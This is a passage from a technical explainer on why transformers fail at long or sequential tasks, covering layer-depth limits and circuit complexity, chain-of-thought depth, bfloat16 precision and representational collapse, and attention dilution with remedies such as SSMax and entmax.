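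To separate the levels, Yang and colleagues used strings of alternating blocks, such as aabbbaab, which has four blocks. They proved that k layers are enough to recognize strings with exactly k + 2 blocks but not strings with exactly k + 3. For the proof, they supposed that a program with too little depth could recognize the strings, then fixed the beginning and end of the string so that the innermost comparisons no longer vary, which removes one level of counting. Repeating this leaves a program of depth 1 that would have to detect the order of the remaining letters, which no program of depth 1 can do.

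They then trained networks with one to ten layers and tested them on strings longer than those in training. The accuracies mostly follow the prediction.

| Layers | Largest number of blocks predicted to be possible | Accuracy at that number | Accuracy with one more block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 22 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 51 |
| 3 | 5 | 100 | 37 |
| 4 | 6 | 100 | 49 |
| 5 | 7 | 100 | 75 |
| 6 | 8 | 95 | 66 |
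| 7 | 9 | 95 | 77 |
| 8 | 10 | 96 | 31 |
| 9 | 11 | 96 | 27 |
| 10 | 12 | 62 | Not tested |

The ten-layer network reached only 62% on a task that ten layers can solve, so training can fail to find a solution that exists. The networks also received no information about position. A network that could compare each letter with the one before it could count the changes, so these numbers are not limits for language models, which do encode position. Yang and colleagues proved that a hierarchy also exists for networks with positional information.

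To compose functions, a network looks up a value in one table and uses the answer to look up a value in the next. In 2025, Chen, Peng and Wu proved a bound for this task that assumes nothing about circuit classes. As Yang and colleagues summarize it, a network with k layers can compose k + 1 functions only if the length of its vectors grows as a power of n. With one more layer, the vectors need to grow only as a power of log n. Extra width can make up for a missing layer in this task, but the width required soon becomes impractical as n grows.

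*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the measurements closest to the cup problem. The experiments used A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. Each input token named one rearrangement, and the network had to give the combined result of all of them. Training supplied the correct running result at every position, so a weak training signal is unlikely to explain the failures. Accuracy collapsed at 16 tokens with two layers and at 64 tokens with four. With eight layers, it was still 88.6% at 64 tokens.

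He and colleagues also measured how far into the input each network's running result stayed correct. It stayed correct for about 8 tokens with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight, on inputs of at most 128 tokens. If every layer did one round of pairwise combination, the figures would be 4, 16 and 256. The two- and four-layer networks exceeded those figures, which is possible because one layer can combine more than two tokens. The eight-layer network fell well short, although the input length may have limited its score.

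A capacity limit should produce this pattern, with correct answers up to a point that rises as the resource grows. But this is weaker evidence than giving the limited adder a third round, because He and colleagues trained each network separately, and the eight-layer network may use a different method from the two-layer one.

### Letting depth grow

A looped transformer comes closer to that test. It applies the same block of layers repeatedly, which adds depth without adding weights. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, a 2025 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal on log-depth transformers, studies how much extra depth a network needs. Svete and colleagues cite its finding that looping lets transformers recognize all regular languages, which are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. The cup problem needs such a machine with 120 states. Pairwise combination works for any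 machine of this kind, and doubling the input length adds one round.

Svete and colleagues generalized this to padded transformers that repeat their block about (log n)ᵈ times. These transformers are as powerful as circuits of depth (log n)ᵈ with the same gates as AC0 or TC0, again depending on whether precision is constant or grows. With d = 1, even constant precision is enough to solve the five-cup problem.

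### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought also adds depth, because each written token starts another forward pass, so the number of dependent steps can grow with the length of the chain. To track the cups, a model can write the arrangement after every swap, so that each pass only has to apply one swap to the latest arrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof covers a network that reads its input and produces one output, and they note that it no longer applies if the network can read its own earlier output.

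The same idea works for any circuit. The model writes the gates' values one at a time, using each pass to look up one gate's inputs and compute its output bit. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Li and co-authors that a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can simulate any circuit with T gates if it writes T steps. They also report that chains of length proportional to log n add only a little power, while chains of length proportional to n are enough for every regular language.

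He and colleagues asked what a trained model can still do without its chain of thought. They call a computation shallow if its depth is constant, and define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit of polynomial size can reach. Addition has a ceiling of 100%. For long inputs from A5, the ceiling is 1/60, the same as guessing. That figure must depend on the assumption that TC0 differs from NC1, since otherwise shallow circuits could solve the task perfectly.

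They proved three theorems that hold for every transformer of fixed depth and log precision, however it was trained:

- *Necessity.* If someone replaces the chain with text that does not depend on it, such as filler, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below. The model then goes from question to answer in a fixed number of passes, and a fixed number of passes is shallow.
- *Depth.* No shallow computation can write chains like those of a model that beats the ceiling. The gap between the two sets of chains, measured as a difference in probability, is at least as large as the model's lead over the ceiling. For a model that is always right on A5, this is 59/60, so a shallow imitator would almost never produce a matching chain.
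- *Locality.* The model reads its answer from the finished chain in one pass, so the long sequential part of the work must already be in the chain.

Small networks behaved as the first theorem predicts. Four-layer networks that wrote the running result after every token were always right on A5, at all lengths up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced these running results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

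Some of their other experiments are weaker evidence about depth. They trained networks to write only every second result, or fewer, and these networks never did better than guessing. But four layers can easily combine two or three rearrangements per step, since they had tracked about 30 in a single pass, so the failure probably came from the training.

The same applies to their tests on Qwen3, a family of open language models. They described the A5 task in words. When the 32-billion-parameter model could write out its reasoning, it got 62% right for four rearrangements and 29% for eight. Without written reasoning, no model in the family exceeded 3%. However, the models did just as badly without it on two similar tasks that shallow circuits can solve at any length. Four rearrangements also need only two rounds of pairwise combination, so a shortage of layers did not cause these failures.

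On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, removing the chain lowered the accuracy of open models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the ceilings of these benchmarks, so we cannot tell from the loss how much of the work has to be sequential. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain. This fits the third theorem, since a single pass can find a sentence that states the answer but cannot put thousands of scrambled tokens back in order.

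### How far the theorems reach

The circuit theorems are asymptotic. They show that a network of fixed depth fails on some inputs once n is large enough, but not how large n must be. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers may solve the same problems easily when n is small.

In practice, cup-tracking inputs may never be large enough to exhaust a large model's layers. Even if each round of pairwise combination took three of GPT-3's 96 layers, the model would have 32 rounds, enough for about four billion swaps. If a model of this size loses track after 16 swaps, it has enough layers for the fast method but may never have learned it, a possibility covered in a later section.

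Depth is more likely to matter for problems with no known fast parallel method. One of Merrill and Sabharwal's examples is Horn satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is free of contradictions. In the worst case each conclusion depends on an earlier one, and no known method finishes in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of log n. A few hundred dependent conclusions could then be too many for one forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal's result for this problem assumes that some problems ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time are outside TC0.

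The result for the cups at log precision rests on the stronger assumption that TC0 differs from NC1, which still appears to be an open question in early December 2026. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems last checked on August 10, describes a missing step that looks small. A threshold circuit of depth d needs at least about n to the power 1 + 2.41⁻ᵈ connections to compute the parity of n bits. The exponent is about 1.012 at depth 5 and approaches 1 as the depth grows. Proving a bound with one fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, at every constant depth for evaluating logical formulas would show that TC0 differs from NC1.

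Such bounds have been very hard to get. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, made the first progress in a decade on threshold circuits only two gates deep. They showed that a function from a class far larger than NC1 needs about n²·⁵ threshold gates in such a circuit.

AI systems settled many questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not whether TC0 and NC1 differ. In November they proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, still described P versus NP as open on December 3, and the blog had explained that the algebraic proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes. An OpenAI model may also have proved that checking a list for duplicates takes slightly more than a linear number of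 gates, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require showing that some problem in NC1 can't be solved at constant depth with any polynomial number of gates.

Most complexity theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but that expectation deserves a little less weight than it did a year ago. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, reports that in October AI models refuted three standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new algorithms are only slightly faster than those assumptions allowed, whereas TC0 = NC1 would be a much bigger surprise.

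Some limits do not depend on the conjecture. For example, no transformer of fixed depth can compute the permanent of every matrix in one pass. The permanent is calculated from the entries of a square matrix like the determinant, but without the minus signs. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Allender that the permanent lies outside the strictly uniform version of TC0, and Chiang showed that transformers of fixed depth lie inside it. The parity argument at constant precision and the layer counts of Yang and colleagues are also unconditional. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, some fixed number of layers might be enough to track five cups indefinitely, but a three-layer network in Yang and colleagues' setting still could not recognize six blocks.

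## Finite precision: when different inputs become the same number

Precision limits how finely a network can record the result of each step. An algorithm may need to treat two inputs differently, but rounding can turn both into the same number. Any later step that uses only that number will then treat them alike.

### Counting in bfloat16

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. The seven bits divide the interval between one power of two and the next into 128 equal steps, so neighboring values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256, or about 0.0039, apart.

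Suppose a network has to decide whether at least 700 of 1,000 tokens are 1s. An attention step gives every token the same weight, and each token's value is 1 if the token is a 1 and 0 otherwise. The result is the fraction of 1s, which a later layer compares with 0.7. With exact arithmetic, this method gives the right answer for every input.

Changing one token moves the fraction by 0.001, about a quarter of a step of 1/256. With 699 ones the fraction is 178.944 steps, and with 700 ones it is 179.2 steps. Both round to 179, as do the fractions for 698 and 701 ones. The later layer receives 0.69921875 in all four cases, so it must give the same answer for 699 ones as for 700, and that answer is always wrong for one of them.

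Rounding preserves some differences between counts. A count of 702 rounds to 180 steps, so the network can distinguish it from 701. The same network can easily distinguish 3 ones from 4, because bfloat16 values lie closer together near zero. But the 501 possible counts from 500 to 1,000 round to only 129 values.

A format with more bits for the digits solves the problem without any change to the method:

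| Format | Bits for the digits | Spacing between 0.5 and 1 | Input length at which counts start to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 1/256 | About 256 |
| FP16 | 10 | 1/2,048 | About 2,000 |
| FP32 | 23 | 1/16,777,216 | About 17 million |

FP16 also has 16 bits in total, but it uses three more of them for digits and covers a smaller range of sizes.

The example rounds only once, after computing the exact average. Rounding after every addition would cause much larger errors. A bfloat16 counter that goes up by one at a time never gets past 256, because 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258 and the standard rule rounds it back down. Hardware usually avoids this by adding in 32 bits and rounding the total.

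A network could also avoid the loss by splitting the count across four attention calculations. Each would count 250 of the tokens, and counts from 0 to 250 all stay distinct in bfloat16. The precision a task needs therefore depends on how the network represents its data.

### Representational collapse

Research on this problem in language models largely began with *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024). They compared a sequence with a copy that has its last token repeated once more, such as 50 ones and 51 ones. They proved that the network's final vectors for the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, provided that positional information fades to zero with distance. This happens because attention weights add up to one, so an extra token changes the average less and less (the next section covers this). Once the difference is smaller than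 the spacing of the number format, the network has to predict the same next token for both sequences. They called this representational collapse.

They also measured the effect in Gemma 7B. When the prompt asked how many ones were in a string of ones, the difference between the two final vectors was close to the limit of the number format at about 50 digits. With random digits, the vectors took longer to converge. In a copying task, putting a comma after every third digit kept them well apart.

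The errors that Barbero and colleagues found in Gemini 1.5, a much larger model, are weaker evidence. They asked it for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, and at about 300 digits it began to answer "one". It did much better with a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1. If rounding had erased the zero everywhere in the network, the hint could not have helped. In the counting tasks, the model's most common answer by far was 100, which looks more like a guess at a round number than an effect of rounding.

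The theorem is also limited to the next token. It shows that two inputs lead to the same next token, but that token might only be the first word of a longer answer. Later tokens can attend to the input again, so the model might still count correctly by working through the string in pieces.

Two papers from 2026 took the idea further. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, dropped the assumption that positional information fades. They showed that changing any one token except the last, in an input of n tokens, moves the output scores of a network with L layers by at most

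C × (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n

where C depends only on the network. The first layer shrinks the change to about 1/n, and each further layer can add a factor of ln n. With one layer, doubling the input halves this limit, so the network may need one more bit to keep the change visible.

### How many outputs a network can produce

The other paper counts every output a network can produce instead of comparing pairs of inputs. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, start from a prompt of m vectors, each a list of d numbers. They assume that every number lies between −r and r, and that the network cannot distinguish values that fall in the same interval of width ε. The argument has three steps:

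1. Each number can take at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values.
2. The prompt contains d × m numbers, so there are at most (1 + 2r/ε)ᵈᵐ distinguishable prompts.
3. If the network always picks the highest-scoring token, each prompt leads to one output. There are therefore at most (1 + 2r/ε)ᵈᵐ different outputs.

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ strings of length n. Some of these must be out of reach once Vⁿ exceeds the number of prompts, which happens when

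n > m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

For example, if a prompt is one vector of two numbers between −1 and 1, and ε is 0.5, each number has at most five distinguishable values, so there are at most 25 distinguishable prompts. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 strings of length three, so at least two are unreachable. At length four, at least 56 of the 81 strings are unreachable. Past the critical length, each additional token divides the largest possible share of reachable strings by V. Random sampling could still produce an unreachable string, but with probability at most one half.

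The formula also shows how much extra precision helps. Halving ε adds roughly one bit to each number. With vectors of 1,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this raises the critical length by about 64 tokens for every vector in the prompt.

Meyer and colleagues tested the formula with a task called cramming. They kept a model's weights fixed and searched for prompt vectors that made the model produce a chosen text exactly. These vectors need not correspond to any words. For a given number of vectors, the search nearly always succeeded up to some text length, then quickly began to fail on longer texts. In Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), as the number of vectors increased from one to five, the length at which half the searches succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion.

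The formula was less accurate about the length itself. Across seven models, it allowed 8 to 20 times as many tokens per vector as the models achieved on passages from books. When Meyer and colleagues accounted for the shape of the region that the vectors occupy, and for common tokens being easier to produce than rare ones, the ratio fell to between 4.6 and 10.8. These ratios probably understate the formula's error, because the formula applies to typical strings, which are random, and the models achieved shorter lengths on random strings than on book passages. However, the true gap could be smaller than measured, because a search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists.

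Copying provides much weaker support. Meyer and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 characters and then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to some length and then dropped abruptly. The formula above does not predict this drop, because a prompt that contains the whole string has more than enough vectors to specify it. Meyer and colleagues instead appeal to a second bound, which holds for prompts of any length but requires a stronger assumption about which prompts the network fails to distinguish. But with vectors of 500 numbers that can each take only three distinguishable values, the critical length in that bound has more than 200 digits. The theory therefore predicts that copying must fail eventually, but not at the lengths where these models failed. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned to copy only strings of about the length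 they were trained on.

### Is a fixed-precision transformer Turing complete?

A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. A type of system is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, there is one such system that gives the same outputs on inputs of any length. A transformer's chain of thought can serve as the tape, which suggests that transformers may be Turing complete, but two recent papers appear to contradict each other on this.

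Qiao and colleagues proved that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing complete, however many steps it writes. Consider a sum such as 1 + 1 + … + 1 with a huge number of terms. The proof shows that the network cannot detect the removal of a certain number of them:

1. The network encodes the distance between two tokens as a set of angles, as most current models do. With a fixed number of decimals, these angles eventually repeat. Qiao and colleagues remove enough terms to shift the rest by a whole number of periods, so that the remaining tokens keep the same position codes.
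2. Each removed token had a huge number of duplicates, with the same vector and the same position code. If the exponential of its attention score rounds to zero, the token contributed nothing. Otherwise, the duplicates already make the sum in the softmax too large for the number format. The computer then treats the sum as infinite and sets every weight in that calculation to zero.
3. In both cases, the attention step gives the same result for the longer and the shorter sum. This holds in every layer and after any text the model might add, so the model writes the same chain of thought and the same answer for both. At least one answer is wrong.

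The third step closes the gap in Barbero and colleagues' theorem because it covers the whole chain, not just the next token. However, the proof needs enormous inputs. With numbers kept to three decimal places, it can require about six billion repetitions per layer.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, reached the opposite conclusion for networks with a fixed number of weights and a fixed number of bits per weight. Their transformer simulates a Post machine, which stores its memory in a queue. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. The transformer's context window, the recent tokens it can read, serves as the queue. The network reads the next symbol from the oldest token in the window and the machine's current state from the newest, then writes a new token. The window moves forward by one token,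 which drops the oldest.

The network finds the oldest token using a position code that marks the far end of the window. The window has to be as long as the memory the computation needs, which usually grows with the input. Handling a longer input therefore usually means lengthening the window and resetting the position code, although all the other weights stay the same. Qiao and colleagues don't allow this because they use one fixed rule for the position code on all inputs. Li and Wang also use hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position, so there is no large sum to overflow. Both theorems can be true because they describe different systems.

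Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most claims of Turing completeness for transformers rest on proofs that use a larger window or more precise numbers for longer inputs, so they describe a family of models and not a single one. If the window and the precision are both fixed, what the system can compute depends on the program that manages its context. If that program replaces old text with a short summary, the system can do no more than a machine with a fixed number of states, which cannot check additions of arbitrary length. A system that can read and write external memory, however, is Turing complete.

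### Changing only the number format

The most direct way to test whether precision causes an error is to change only the number format. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* by training small transformers from scratch on arithmetic in either bfloat16 or FP32. Both formats gave more than 94% accuracy when adding two numbers of up to 32 digits. On sums of three binary numbers, the FP32 networks stayed almost perfect, while the bfloat16 networks got much worse between 7 and 10 digits. In binary multiplication, the bfloat16 networks' accuracy dropped sharply at 13 digits.

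Feng and colleagues link these results to theorems. With constant precision and a fixed number of layers, a transformer stays within AC0, so it needs an impractically large network to multiply long numbers or add many of them. With precision that grows as log n, a network of moderate size is enough. The multiplication results fit these theorems, but the trouble with three-number sums remains unexplained, because a circuit can turn three numbers into two with the same total in one parallel step, leaving an ordinary addition. Each network was also trained in the format it ran in, so bfloat16 may have made the task harder to learn rather than to carry out.

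Their test of Llama-3.1-8B avoids this problem because the model had already been trained. Compressing its weights from 16 bits to 4 lowered accuracy on every arithmetic task, by nearly 20 percentage points on longer sums of three numbers. But rounding the weights may introduce a bug by changing the procedure itself, whereas rounding intermediate results limits only how accurately the network can carry it out.

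In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) trained six-layer transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a standard search. When the training puzzles needed up to 16,384 tokens, the networks did badly on long searches, even ones well below that length. Raising the precision from bfloat16 to FP32 made almost no difference, but networks with eight layers did well.

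Brösamle and Eckstein's theory suggests why precision may matter so little. They designed transformers whose intermediate values are only −1, 0 or 1. These networks represent each position in binary across many entries of a vector. After each attention step, a small network moves any value that is off by up to a quarter back to the nearest of the three. They calculate that bfloat16 is enough for this design up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Some earlier designs instead pack large counts into single numbers, and rounding can break them on short inputs even with 32 bits.

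Number formats have a different effect on reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with the same prompts on 12 hardware setups, varying the type and number of processors and how many prompts they handled at once. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so with exact arithmetic every setup would have produced the same output.

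The hardware setups produced different results because they add numbers in different orders. In bfloat16, 0.0016 + 0.0027 is about 0.0043, and adding this to 1 gives 1.0078, the next value above 1. But adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1, and then adding 0.0027 still gives 1. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across the 12 setups on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems.

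| Model | bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The runs diverged where two tokens were nearly tied. In one example, one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Each run then continued from different text. Reasoning models had more of these near-ties, and their long answers gave them more chances to diverge.

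FP32 makes the setups agree, but these results do not show that it makes a model more accurate, since the setups could agree on a wrong answer. The errors also don't fit the pattern of capacity-limited execution. They are closer to slips, but they depend on the hardware setup rather than on chance, so they can recur exactly when the setup stays the same. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares bfloat16 and FP16 on a single processor, handling one prompt at a time. Each format reproduced its own output exactly, but the two formats could give different outputs.

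Rounding can change a model's choice only if it shifts the scores by more than the margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct output and that of the highest-scoring alternative. In the counting example and in representational collapse, the margin shrinks as the input grows, until rounding removes it. If a model gives the same wrong answer by a wide margin in both bfloat16 and FP32, as it might for a short sum such as 147 + 255, the cause is probably not precision.

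## Diluted attention: when the right token is found but outweighed

Attention can give the right token the highest score and still pass on little of its value. The weights add up to one, so every extra token takes a small share from the others, and thousands of them can together outweigh the right one. This is called attention dilution, or dispersion in some papers, and it would occur even if the network stored every number exactly.

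### Why every weight shrinks

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that ordinary attention cannot avoid dilution on long enough inputs. Suppose all n scores lie between m and M, and call the difference M − m the spread, δ. The proof limits the weight of any one token:

1. The numerator of the softmax formula is at most exp(M).
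2. Each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m), so their sum is at least n × exp(m).
3. The weight is therefore at most exp(M) / (n × exp(m)), which equals exp(δ) / n.

Swapping the two limits shows that the weight is also at least exp(−δ) / n. If the spread stays fixed while the input grows, doubling the number of tokens halves both bounds on the weight, so even the highest-scoring token's weight tends to zero.

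A finite vocabulary keeps the spread within a fixed limit. Every token starts as one of a finite list of vectors, so all of them lie in a bounded region. The small network in each layer is a continuous function, which maps a bounded region to another bounded region. An attention step outputs a weighted average of vectors, which stays inside any convex region that contains them. After a fixed number of layers, the queries and keys still lie in a region whose size does not depend on n, so their dot products are bounded too.

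This argument fails for some position encodings. The angle-based encoding from the previous section rotates queries and keys without making them longer, so the limit still holds. Another method, ALiBi, subtracts from each score a penalty that grows with distance, so scores have no lower limit and attention can stay on nearby tokens however long the input is.

### How much weight one token can get

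Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, while it read a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across the model's attention heads, which are the parallel attention calculations in each layer, the spread averaged 5.69. The best case for a single token is to have the top score while all the others share the bottom one. Its weight is then

e^5.69 / (e^5.69 + n − 1)

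Since e^5.69 is about 296, the token gets 75% of the weight among 100 tokens, 23% among 1,000 and 3% among 10,000. In the code file, it could get about 7%. Real scores are less favorable. If the scores of 100 tokens were evenly spaced across the same range, the highest-scoring token would get only about 6%.

But the spread varied widely between heads, from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B and from 0.09 to 32.74 in the larger Gemma 7B. In the best case, a head with a spread of 14.78 can still give one token more than 70% of the weight among a million. Its attention will also become diluted eventually, but perhaps only at lengths that nobody uses. A small spread is not always a fault, because some heads need to average. For example, the counting network in the previous section gave every token the same weight.

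Training also does little to increase the spread beyond what the training inputs require, because once attention is sharp on those inputs, a larger spread hardly improves the output. A larger spread requires larger network weights or longer vectors, and many designs rescale the vectors to a standard length.

### Finding the largest of many items

To isolate the effect, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to name the class of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The sets used in training contained 5 to 16 items.

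On sets of 16, the network was right 98.6% of the time. Without further training, its accuracy was 89.7% on 128 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384, where guessing would give 10%. Plots of the attention weights showed a sharp peak on the largest item in small sets and a flatter peak as the sets grew.

Larger sets are also harder because their highest priorities are closer together. The average gap between the top two is about 1/17 with 16 items but only 1/1,025 with 1,024. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects both the greater number of competing items and the smaller gap.

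### Outweighed or outscored

The correct token can be outweighed because it has the highest score but too small a share of the attention weight, or because a wrong token scores higher. Sharpening attention fixes the first problem but can worsen the second.

The usual way to sharpen attention is to divide every score by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores. Suppose the right token scores 6 and the other 999 tokens score 0. In a second case, one of those 999 scores 6.5 instead.

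| Temperature | Right token, no rival | Right token, with rival | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 20% | 32% |
| 1/2 | 99% | 27% | 73% |
| 1/4 | 100% | 12% | 88% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature always helps if there is no rival token. When there is one, moderate sharpening still helps slightly because it takes attention away from the 998 irrelevant tokens, but further sharpening favors the rival. At zero temperature, the rival gets all the attention because it has the highest score.

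This is why zero temperature can lower a trained network's accuracy. At temperature 1, the right token's value still makes up a fifth of the blend, and later layers may be able to recover the answer from it. At temperature zero, those layers receive only the wrong token's value. Veličković and colleagues add that the large weights needed for sharp attention encourage overfitting, which makes a wrong item more likely to score highest in a larger set.

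Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured both kinds of failure in one model. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and a query, then write the code number of the document that answers the query. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. In layer 19, where the model selects the first digit of the code number, they checked whether any of the 16 heads scored the right document highest. They also measured the size of that document's contribution relative to the layer's whole attention output.

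The table shows their results on MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. The last column is for a conventional search model that is built from the same network and compares the query with each document separately.

| Documents | Some head scores the right one highest | Its relative contribution | Correct answers | Correct with separate comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98% | 0.91 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
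| 2,500 | 51% | 0.19 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 33% | 0.06 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 0.01 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

At 5,000 documents, some head still found the right one for a third of the queries, but the document contributed almost nothing to the output. By 10,000, hardly any head found it, so the model was suffering from both failures. (One row of the paper's results table instead puts the share of queries with a successful head near 100% at every size, which contradicts its analysis.)

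The search model has no shared total of attention to dilute, yet it also fell to 20.2%. Much of the decline on these queries must therefore come from the growing number of plausible wrong documents. For the same reason, dilution may not explain all of the decline in Google's Gemini-3-flash, which fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same collections. Dilution is a better explanation on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. With 10,000 documents, the search model was still right 79.5% of the time, but the language model was right only 0.5% of the time.

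### Sharpening attention as the input grows

Veličković and colleagues proposed an adaptive temperature, which lowers a head's temperature by an amount that depends on how evenly the head spreads its weights. They fitted the rule to examples in which the largest item did not have the highest score, because in all other cases the best temperature is zero. In the trained maximum-finding network, the method raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. The gain was under four percentage points at every size, so most of the errors remained.

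An earlier experiment produced much larger gains in language models. Chi, Fan and Rudnicky (2023), in *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation*, studied Flan-T5, a family of Google models. In one retrieval task, the XL model's average top attention weight fell from 0.28 at 512 tokens to 0.12 at 15,000. The researchers lowered the temperature on long inputs until the average top weight matched its value on short ones. This raised the model's accuracy at looking up one of 680 numbered lines from 26% to 62%.

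This is good evidence that dilution caused many of the errors, because the network's parameters did not change. But the result depends on how the temperature is chosen. In a smaller Flan-T5 model, the same method raised accuracy on conversations with 25 topics from 83% to 98%. Choosing the temperature by matching entropy, another measure of how spread out the attention weights are, lowered accuracy to 3%.

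A simpler rule multiplies every score by s × ln n, where n is the number of tokens and s is a constant that the network can learn. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, calls this SSMax. Suppose one token leads all the others by Δ. Its weight is then

n^(sΔ) / (n^(sΔ) + n − 1)

If sΔ is greater than 1, the first term grows faster than n, so the weight approaches one instead of zero. With a lead of 5 and s = 0.43, the token gets more than 99.9% of the weight among 10,000 tokens, whereas ordinary softmax gives it 1.5%. If the lead is smaller than 1/s, or about 2.3 here, the token's weight still approaches zero as the input grows.

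Nakanishi chose the logarithm after training a network that learned a separate multiplier for each input length. The learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. Models trained with SSMax on 1,024-token sequences could find a planted fact fairly reliably in texts about ten times as long. Adding SSMax only after training helped less.

Theoretical work supports the same rate. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified model in which all the tokens' vectors collapse toward one direction if the multiplier grows more slowly than log n, and each token attends only to itself if it grows faster. At the critical rate, according to *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), attention settles on a roughly constant number of tokens and still depends on their content.

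However, one multiplier may not suit every head. A head that has to average the whole input needs no sharpening, so *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues for scaling each head separately.

### Giving irrelevant tokens no weight at all

Softmax never gives a token exactly zero weight. Sparse attention methods do, so that irrelevant tokens can't add up. One such method, entmax, subtracts a threshold τ from the scaled scores and sets anything negative to zero. In the version most often used in the experiments below, the weight of a token with score z is

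(z/2 − τ)² if z/2 is greater than τ, and 0 otherwise

with τ chosen so that the weights add up to one. Take the scores 2, 0 and 0, for which softmax gave the first position a weight of 0.79. Here τ is 0, so the weights are exactly 1, 0 and 0. Adding a million more tokens with a score of 0 would change nothing.

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, compared entmax and ASEntmax with softmax and SSMax. ASEntmax is a version of entmax in which each head learns to rescale its scores according to the input's length and content. In the lookup task, small networks trained on inputs of 64 tokens had to find the values for given keys. In the passkey task, language models with 420 million parameters, trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens, had to find a number hidden in filler text.

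| Method | Lookup, 16,384 tokens | Lookup, 65,536 tokens | Passkey, 8,000 tokens | Passkey, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| SSMax | 90.6% | 26.7% | 92.0% | 75.2% |
| Entmax | 66.8% | 9.3% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| ASEntmax | 99.0% | 95.3% | 99.8% | 97.4% |

Sparsity alone was not enough. Vasylenko and colleagues explain that the range of scores tends to widen as tokens are added, so entmax with a fixed temperature may cut off tokens that the network needs. Once a head gives a token zero weight, later layers can't recover any of that token's value from that head.

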